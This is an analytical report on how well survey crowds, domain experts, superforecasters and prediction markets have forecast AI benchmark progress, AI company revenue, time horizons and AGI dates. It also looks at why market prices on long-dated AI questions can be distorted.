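The most complete recent test is a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asking people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents after filtering. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they were not a random sample. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

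The crowd forecast is the median of the respondents' median predictions. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and development.

| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
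| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right. That is fair, given that the crowd expected large gains within a year, but two of the five forecasts were well below the outcome. Epoch AI made its assessment when the OSWorld result was listed as 66.3%. The later correction to 72.6% roughly doubled the crowd's error on that benchmark, from about 6 points to nearly 13.

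The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and those made afterwards had a median about 10 points above it. The overall median was 40% because it combined people who expected too little with people who expected too much, so a different mix of early and late replies would have given a different number.

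The survey's organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45% on Cybench, so the survey materials gave the record as 35%. Respondents predicted a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved their error. Epoch AI found two other causes in respondents' explanations. Some judged by how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the trend, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

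The crowd's median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high. It would have required one model to solve slightly more of the problems than the 87% that all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved between them. Respondents had sensibly pointed out that companies trained their models heavily for this kind of task, and that scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale.

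Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and better models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable.

### Risk levels

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models would be in several areas if they had no safeguards. Survey respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

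| Risk area | Rise in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result |

OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end without a result too, because the new system tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI later counted the question as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. Many respondents had doubted that a model would devise a truly new threat, but a model could also meet that standard by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

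How well the crowd did depends on whether the disputed result is counted. With all three results, its Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Excluding the disputed result improves the score to 0.14, which would look like real skill.

### Revenue and public concern

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
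| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Annualized revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead, which would be lower. But of the 33 who explained their forecast, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year's total. The rest were vague.

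An outdated starting value contributed more to the error. The $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the three companies' actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from faster growth than expected. Revenue rose 4.8-fold over the next year, while many respondents extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

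Benchmark scores were easier to forecast than revenue, partly because respondents had frequent public results to extend, whereas they learned about private companies' revenue from occasional press reports. AI companies also work directly on raising benchmark scores, while revenue depends on customers as well. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects so that forecasters have better trends to start from.

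How large an error looks also depends on the scale. A percentage can't exceed 100, so a forecast of 88% can't be too low by more than 12 points, while revenue has no such ceiling. The Cybench forecast looks much worse when measured by the tasks that AI still fails. The crowd expected models to fail 38% of the tasks, but they failed 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of about two, nearly the same as for revenue.

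The forecast of public concern was off by a factor of three in the other direction. A few respondents forecast more than about 5%, some because they expected job losses and growing worries about AI safety to sharply increase public attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number, which would make the error less interesting than it looks.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and roughly a third of those who answered each question did.

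| Question | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, close to the intended 80% and much better than the numerical forecasts in the 2021 review. People were clearly too confident about revenue. They may have had a fair sense of how much benchmark scores vary from year to year but no similar experience with companies that grow this fast.

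### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

People with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench, where the crowd's median was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. Neither they nor people with longer timelines were consistently more accurate.

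People who expect AGI later may still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. A large part of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards general AI, so two people can make the same forecast for FrontierMath and be 20 years apart on AGI.

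The AI Futures Project wrote that, because the crowd was about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world approximately on track for the crowd's median AGI date of 2030. But the respondents who expected AGI after 2030 forecast the same benchmarks at least as well, so the results support their dates just as much.

### Scores since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a new accuracy score for Metaculus's questions about AI since 2023. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, but they assess how well AI systems forecast, rather than how well people forecast AI.

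*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) informally scored Manifold's markets by topic, using resolved yes-or-no markets that had lasted at least a week and had at least three traders. The score is the fraction by which the markets' Brier score is lower than that of someone who always forecasts the share of the topic's markets that resolved yes. A score of 0 means no improvement over that baseline, and 1 means perfect forecasts.

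| Topic | Markets | Resolved yes | Three days after opening | Halfway | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Manifold's AI markets were about as accurate as its sports markets and a little less accurate than its political ones. Their ordinary Brier score improved from about 0.18 shortly after opening to 0.15 halfway through and 0.08 just before resolution. The last figure overstates their forecasting skill, because the answer is often nearly known by then. Across all topics, new markets a year from resolution were hardly more accurate than the base rate.

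Early prices across the whole site were about 8 points too high on average. Thousands of markets on New Year's resolutions probably contributed a lot to this error, and the analysis has no separate figure for AI markets. A commenter pointed out that the filters use information nobody has when a market opens, such as how long it will last and how many people will trade. The author agreed and planned to withdraw the post, so these scores are only a rough indication.

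Nobody seems to have published an accuracy score for AI questions alone on Kalshi or Polymarket. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) covers 353 million trades on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025, but AI is not one of its six subjects. Its overall results are not a safe guide to AI questions, because accuracy varied so much between subjects. On Kalshi, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

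Badly written rules make such scoring harder. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on the top AI model of the month whose published rule didn't name the leaderboard that would decide it. A trader could be right about every model's abilities and still lose because Kalshi intended to use a different ranking.

### How much a few related questions can show

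All these studies involve fewer independent tests than their number of questions suggests. One powerful new model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once, so a crowd that underestimates it will be wrong on all of them together. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, an average over them is about as reliable as one over this many independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

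With a correlation of 0.1, 64 questions provide about as much evidence as 9 independent ones. For the 2021 review, even a correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that 11 or fewer of the 41 developments would happen from 2.5% to roughly 12%, so the low count is no longer strong evidence that forecasters expected too much.

The evidence that crowds underestimate AI progress on benchmarks has the same weakness. Hypermind, Metaculus and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU, so their misses partly reflect the same few surprises. The misses in Prieto's tournament covered a wider set of benchmarks, so they are better evidence of a general tendency. In 2025 the errors went in both directions, and in February 2026 the traders' forecasts in Manifold's August horizon market were again too low. Adding a few points to every benchmark forecast would have improved most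 of them but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified.

Having 421 respondents makes the median steadier but doesn't solve this problem, because the results cover only one year, 2025, and the benchmark results came from the same few companies. AI Digest's 2026 survey, which covers the period to the end of December, will add a second year of results from a similar set of questions.

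## Crowds compared with experts and superforecasters

To compare two groups of forecasters fairly, researchers need to ask them the same question on the same date and score their answers the same way. Very few comparisons between crowds and experts on AI meet all three conditions.

The date of a forecast matters because one announcement can change forecasts overnight. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who forecast the FrontierMath record after OpenAI announced o3 gave a median about 40 points higher than people who had answered before. The scoring rule matters too. If one forecaster gives an event an 8.6% chance, another gives it 2.3%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.84 and 0.95. Both look almost equally wrong, since the worst possible score is 1. The forecaster who said 8.6% does clearly better on the logarithmic score, with −2.45 against −3.77.

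METR's staff and Manifold's traders made similar forecasts, but the comparison isn't fair because the traders answered later and could read the staff's answers. Ajeya Cotra's answers to the AI Digest survey allow a fairer comparison, since she submitted them on 13 December 2024, while the survey was open to everyone else. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The crowd's median was too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on Cybench and OSWorld. She forecast about $17 billion in revenue for AI companies and the crowd forecast $16 billion, but the actual figure was about $30 billion. However, one person's answers are weak evidence about experts in general.

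Three projects asked experts and superforecasters identical questions at the same time: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and a small pilot study by METR. None had a separate group of Metaculus or Manifold users, so any comparison of those platforms with experts is indirect.

### Experts and superforecasters on resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast on 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes were about AI, and the institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened.

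| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are far from independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them and two are about competition mathematics. Together they favour the experts more strongly than a single outcome would, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

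The experts' advantage on AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field. Climate experts had the same tendency, and it made their forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

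Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups.

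The combined forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a forecast of no change. Individual participants beat neither. The questions favored these simple methods, though, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of no change would still have missed all four AI outcomes.

The tournament also tested whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. So the experts' better record on AI benchmarks does little to show whose date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to believe. The tournament included a more direct test, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.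 Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts of time horizons in 2026

LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median answers.

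| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI first completes 8-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

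The experts' median forecast almost exactly matches METR's old trend of one doubling every seven months. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months. A doubling time of four months would have led to about 6.4 hours. In January, METR had published doubling times shorter than five months, so the typical panellist either gave them little weight or expected growth to slow down.

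Press reports of METR's November update did not include an 80% horizon, but Mythos Preview's results allow a rough estimate. Its 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which METR put at 16 hours or more. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reported, and the same ratio applies, its 80% horizon is at most about eight hours. Eight hours is more than twice the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the level they expected in 2030. However, the ratio varies between models, and METR had changed its tasks.

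The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growing from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027, but the median answer was 2030. The two medians may come from different people, and some panellists may have doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons. If neither explains the gap, the typical expert expected progress to slow sharply after 2026.

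Cotra revised her forecast much more quickly. In January, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon of 2026 was 24 hours. After seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised it to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. METR's set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

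She also argued that very long tasks may not be much harder than fairly long ones. A project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs that several people can share, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project and hand out the pieces to others, and there might be no clear limit on how long a project they could complete. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

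The horizon would have to double about every three and a half months to get from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December. If the 40-hour working week reported in November is right, her January forecast of 24 hours was closer than her later forecast of 100. Forty hours is about 0.7 doublings above 24 and 1.3 below 100, and it matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast. She was right to raise her estimate but seems to have raised it too far. This comparison is provisional because her 100 hours referred to what agents could truly do on such tasks, which she doubted METR could measure, and another model could still set a record before the year ends.

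### Will AI speed up its own development?

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about whether AI would accelerate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts and ten superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters forecast the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. For example, if a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the earlier rate. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters'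 was 8%.

Participants then made forecasts assuming that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that observing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement. Assuming high scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to achieve them by 2027.

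Oddly, the experts' median barely changed. If the ability to do month-long research makes a threefold acceleration more likely, learning that AI will develop it should raise the experts' estimate, unless they were already nearly certain that it would. With only eight people, the result could also be due to chance.

The two groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed that progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, while experts generally assumed that such rapid progress would mean AGI.

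Other researchers have used these numbers with too little caution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the forecast of "an 8–20% chance" in its best evidence for acceleration. The two figures are the medians of two tiny groups, not the ends of a range of uncertainty. METR itself described the results as only suggestive. The experts were also an unusual group, because all of them had some experience forecasting AI trends.

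AI has since taken over much of the work inside AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work in Anthropic's research and development. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures show who does the work, but not how much faster progress has become. In its November report on Anthropic, METR measured an acceleration to 1.9 times the earlier rate, but on a benchmark index rather than in effective compute.

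The pilot's deadline may also determine the answer. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would leave only about six months for the resulting acceleration to show up. The experts could therefore be right about how AI speeds up research but be marked wrong because the acceleration came after the deadline.

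Cotra forecast a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as the leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and have its progress on benchmarks slow by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high. After the Opus 4.6 result, she thought it was about right again, although she considered automation much more likely within three to five years than within one.

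### Median dates for general AI

The longest series of expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveys researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026). The main question is when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates from all four rounds.

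| Survey | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied.

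A headline date from this survey also depends on the analysis. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so an analyst who averages the probabilities would report 2040. An analyst who takes the median would get 40% and report a later year.

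LEAP's eighth wave used a more detailed definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did, so they were forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as AI.

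The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The middle half of the conditional distribution ran from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Without the condition, the experts' date would be later. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional distribution, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. The result is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions.

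Answers are very different under a looser definition of AGI. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had worked on AI papers, using a definition that required only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 46.6% chose two years or less and 66% chose five years or less, so the median answer was three to five years. Even under this definition, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

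The table puts these dates beside those from the forecasting platforms and other groups.

| Source | What AI must be able to do | Survey date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project forecasters | Automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test, a pronoun test and SAT mathematics, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* | July 2026 | August 2028 |
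| Cybernews poll of researchers | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |
| AI Digest survey | Outperform people at every task | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge, programming and robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
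| LEAP superforecasters | Outperform top professionals in all non-physical occupations | April to May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | The same | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Make every occupation fully automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |

### How much of the spread comes from the questions

The dates in the table span 71 years, and 56 of those years lie between the answers to two questions in the same AI Impacts survey. The surveyed researchers put the automation of all tasks at 2042 and of all occupations at 2098. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Without the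 2098 figure, the dates span about 23 years.

Sarma and colleagues also list framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, some researchers give the year by which an outcome reaches a fixed probability, while others give its probability by a fixed year. These two forms can lead to different dates even when the outcome is defined the same way.

The most important gap for judging forecasting platforms is the 18 years between Metaculus's date for the first general AI and the LEAP experts' date. LEAP has stricter conditions on professional work and cost, and it requires most of the panel to agree. Metaculus requires robotics, which LEAP leaves out. LEAP's date is also conditional, and removing the condition widens the gap to about 25 years.

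The same group's forecast date can change with the definition. Metaculus's date is about four years later for the harder question than for the easier one, and the AI Impacts survey's date is 56 years later for occupations than for tasks. Differences in definition could therefore explain between about a quarter and all of the 18-year gap.

The choice of respondents also matters. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest and AI Impacts both asked when machines would outperform people at every task. AI Digest's respondents, who came mostly from its newsletter and social media, gave a median of 2030, while AI Impacts' researchers gave 2042. The surveys' definitions and dates are too similar to explain much of this 12-year gap. Question format may explain some of it, but most of it probably comes from who answered.

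By contrast, the difference between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question in the same weeks, is only three years.

### Are experts too slow, or platform users too early?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated near-term AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave too little probability to the benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. One model nearly reached the LEAP survey's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed.

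Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's panellists also raised their average forecast of the impact AI would have by 2040. They rated it on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

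Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks don't necessarily put AGI far too late. Suppose LEAP's experts assumed a doubling time of seven months when the true figure was four, and their AGI date depended entirely on this pace. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to about 14, giving 2040, which is a large correction but still several years later than Metaculus's date. The correction should be smaller if experts expect the delay to come from problems that benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) pointed out in its analysis of the AI Digest survey that a late AGI date need not rest on pessimism about benchmarks.

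Platform forecasts may be skewed because users choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to follow questions about it. AI Digest's respondents show how strong such selection can be. Three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI above 10%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 51% of researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more, though the question was worded differently. AI Digest's respondents are a different group from Metaculus's users, however, and nobody appears to have measured how far the people who forecast AGI dates on Metaculus differ from other informed people.

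Experts are a self-selected group too. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey did not reply. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. This could make the survey's forecast dates too late, because those researchers tend to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it.

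Insiders and outsiders can have very different expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares two August 2026 surveys, in which 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* (2026) reports that the figure for US adults was 44% in September. Staff use unreleased models and know things the public doesn't, but they have also chosen to work at a company that expects AI to become very powerful.

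Superforecasters are a useful check because they qualified through accuracy on other subjects, not through an interest in AI. In 2022 they were the more sceptical group, but in LEAP's 2026 survey they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on both horizon questions and gave 2047 as the date for AGI, compared with the experts' 2050. If excessive caution among AI specialists were the main reason for LEAP's late date, superforecasters should have given a much earlier one. The similar dates make LEAP's strict question a more likely explanation, though superforecasters' poor record on AI in 2022 means both groups could be too cautious.

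There is therefore fairly strong evidence that experts underestimate progress over the next year or two, but only weak evidence that their AGI dates are decades too late. There is also evidence of selection among platform users, but it is indirect. Asking Metaculus users LEAP's exact AGI question would test for selection directly. If their median stayed close to 2032, the 18-year gap would be mainly due to who answers. If it moved to the 2040s, the gap would be mainly due to differences between the questions.

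## Whether a market price is a good estimate of AI progress

If a contract on AI is too cheap, anyone who knows better can profit by buying it, and their buying raises the price. This is the main reason for trusting a market price, but it works only if five things are true:

1. Traders hold the relevant information.
2. They gain by being accurate.
3. They trade enough to correct errors.
4. The contract measures what readers care about.
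5. Accuracy on questions that settle soon carries over to questions about the distant future.

Most of these conditions hold at least roughly for a heavily traded real-money contract that settles within months, but several can fail at once for a contract on the arrival of AGI.

### What traders know

Most people who bet on AI read the same public benchmarks, news reports and METR's time-horizon chart. The best evidence is inside the AI companies, where staff use unreleased models and know when the next one is due. METR's staff can also know a model's time horizon before they publish it. If these people don't trade, the price reflects only public information.

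Some insiders do trade. In the best-documented case at an AI company, OpenAI fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. In an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so it isn't confirmed that any of them were on a model release.

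The evidence about product releases is weaker. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on OpenAI events. In one example, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. This looks like insider trading, but nobody has proved it, and anyone who searches a large market for well-timed bets will also find some lucky ones.

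A case unrelated to AI shows how inside knowledge can spread to other traders. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket. He allegedly bet that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025 when other traders gave this almost no chance. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Discord users noticed the account's large bets and told others to look at them. The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges.

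According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders, arguing that their bets are a useful signal. That argument has merit, but it is becoming harder to rely on. AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar people from trading on confidential information or on events they can influence. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the information that could expose employees to prosecution. On 26 October 2026, a federal court refused to dismiss the first US indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, against a soldier accused of betting on a military operation. These measures protect other traders, but if they work, they also keep the best-informed people's knowledge out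 of the price.

Inside knowledge of a release date is useful for only a short time. The suspected insider bets on OpenAI's browser came hours before the launch, too late to help most people plan around it. Knowledge of what unreleased models can do matters for longer. For example, METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason Eli Lifland brought his forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about three years. Before METR published it, someone trading only on public information could not have revised their forecast for that reason.

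### What a correct forecast earns

Manifold uses play money, so its traders have little financial reason to spend days researching a question. But its AI markets have been about as accurate as its sports markets, which suggests that reputation and enjoyment motivate enough people to keep prices accurate on ordinary questions.

Real money creates a different problem on distant questions, because it earns nothing while it is tied up in a contract. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI milestone has a 60% chance, the contract pays out in ten years, and a safe account earns 5% a year. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1/1.05^10, or about 61 cents, today. The two kinds of share are therefore worth

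YES: 0.60 × 0.61 = 37 cents

NO: 0.40 × 0.61 = 25 cents.

Buying YES makes sense only at 37 cents or less. Buying NO makes sense only at 25 cents or less, so the YES price has to reach 75 cents before anyone should bet against the milestone. Between 37 and 75 cents, traders have no reason to correct the price. Even a trader who knows that a price of 45 cents is 15 points too low would earn more by leaving her money in the bank.

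If p is the true probability and d is today's value of a dollar paid when the market resolves, the price can be anywhere from p × d to 1 − (1 − p) × d. The table shows this range at an interest rate of 5%.

| Time until payment | True probability 60% | True probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% to 60% | 10% to 11% |
| 1 year | 57% to 62% | 10% to 14% |
| 5 years | 47% to 69% | 8% to 29% |
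| 10 years | 37% to 75% | 6% to 45% |

The interest traders could earn elsewhere hardly matters for a market on next quarter's best model. Over ten years, it can leave an event with a 10% chance priced at 45%, because betting against the event ties up a lot of money for a small gain.

A trader doesn't have to wait ten years, since she can sell her shares as soon as their price rises. But her buyer must also weigh the possible return against the wait, so the trader is betting on other people's future opinions as much as on AI.

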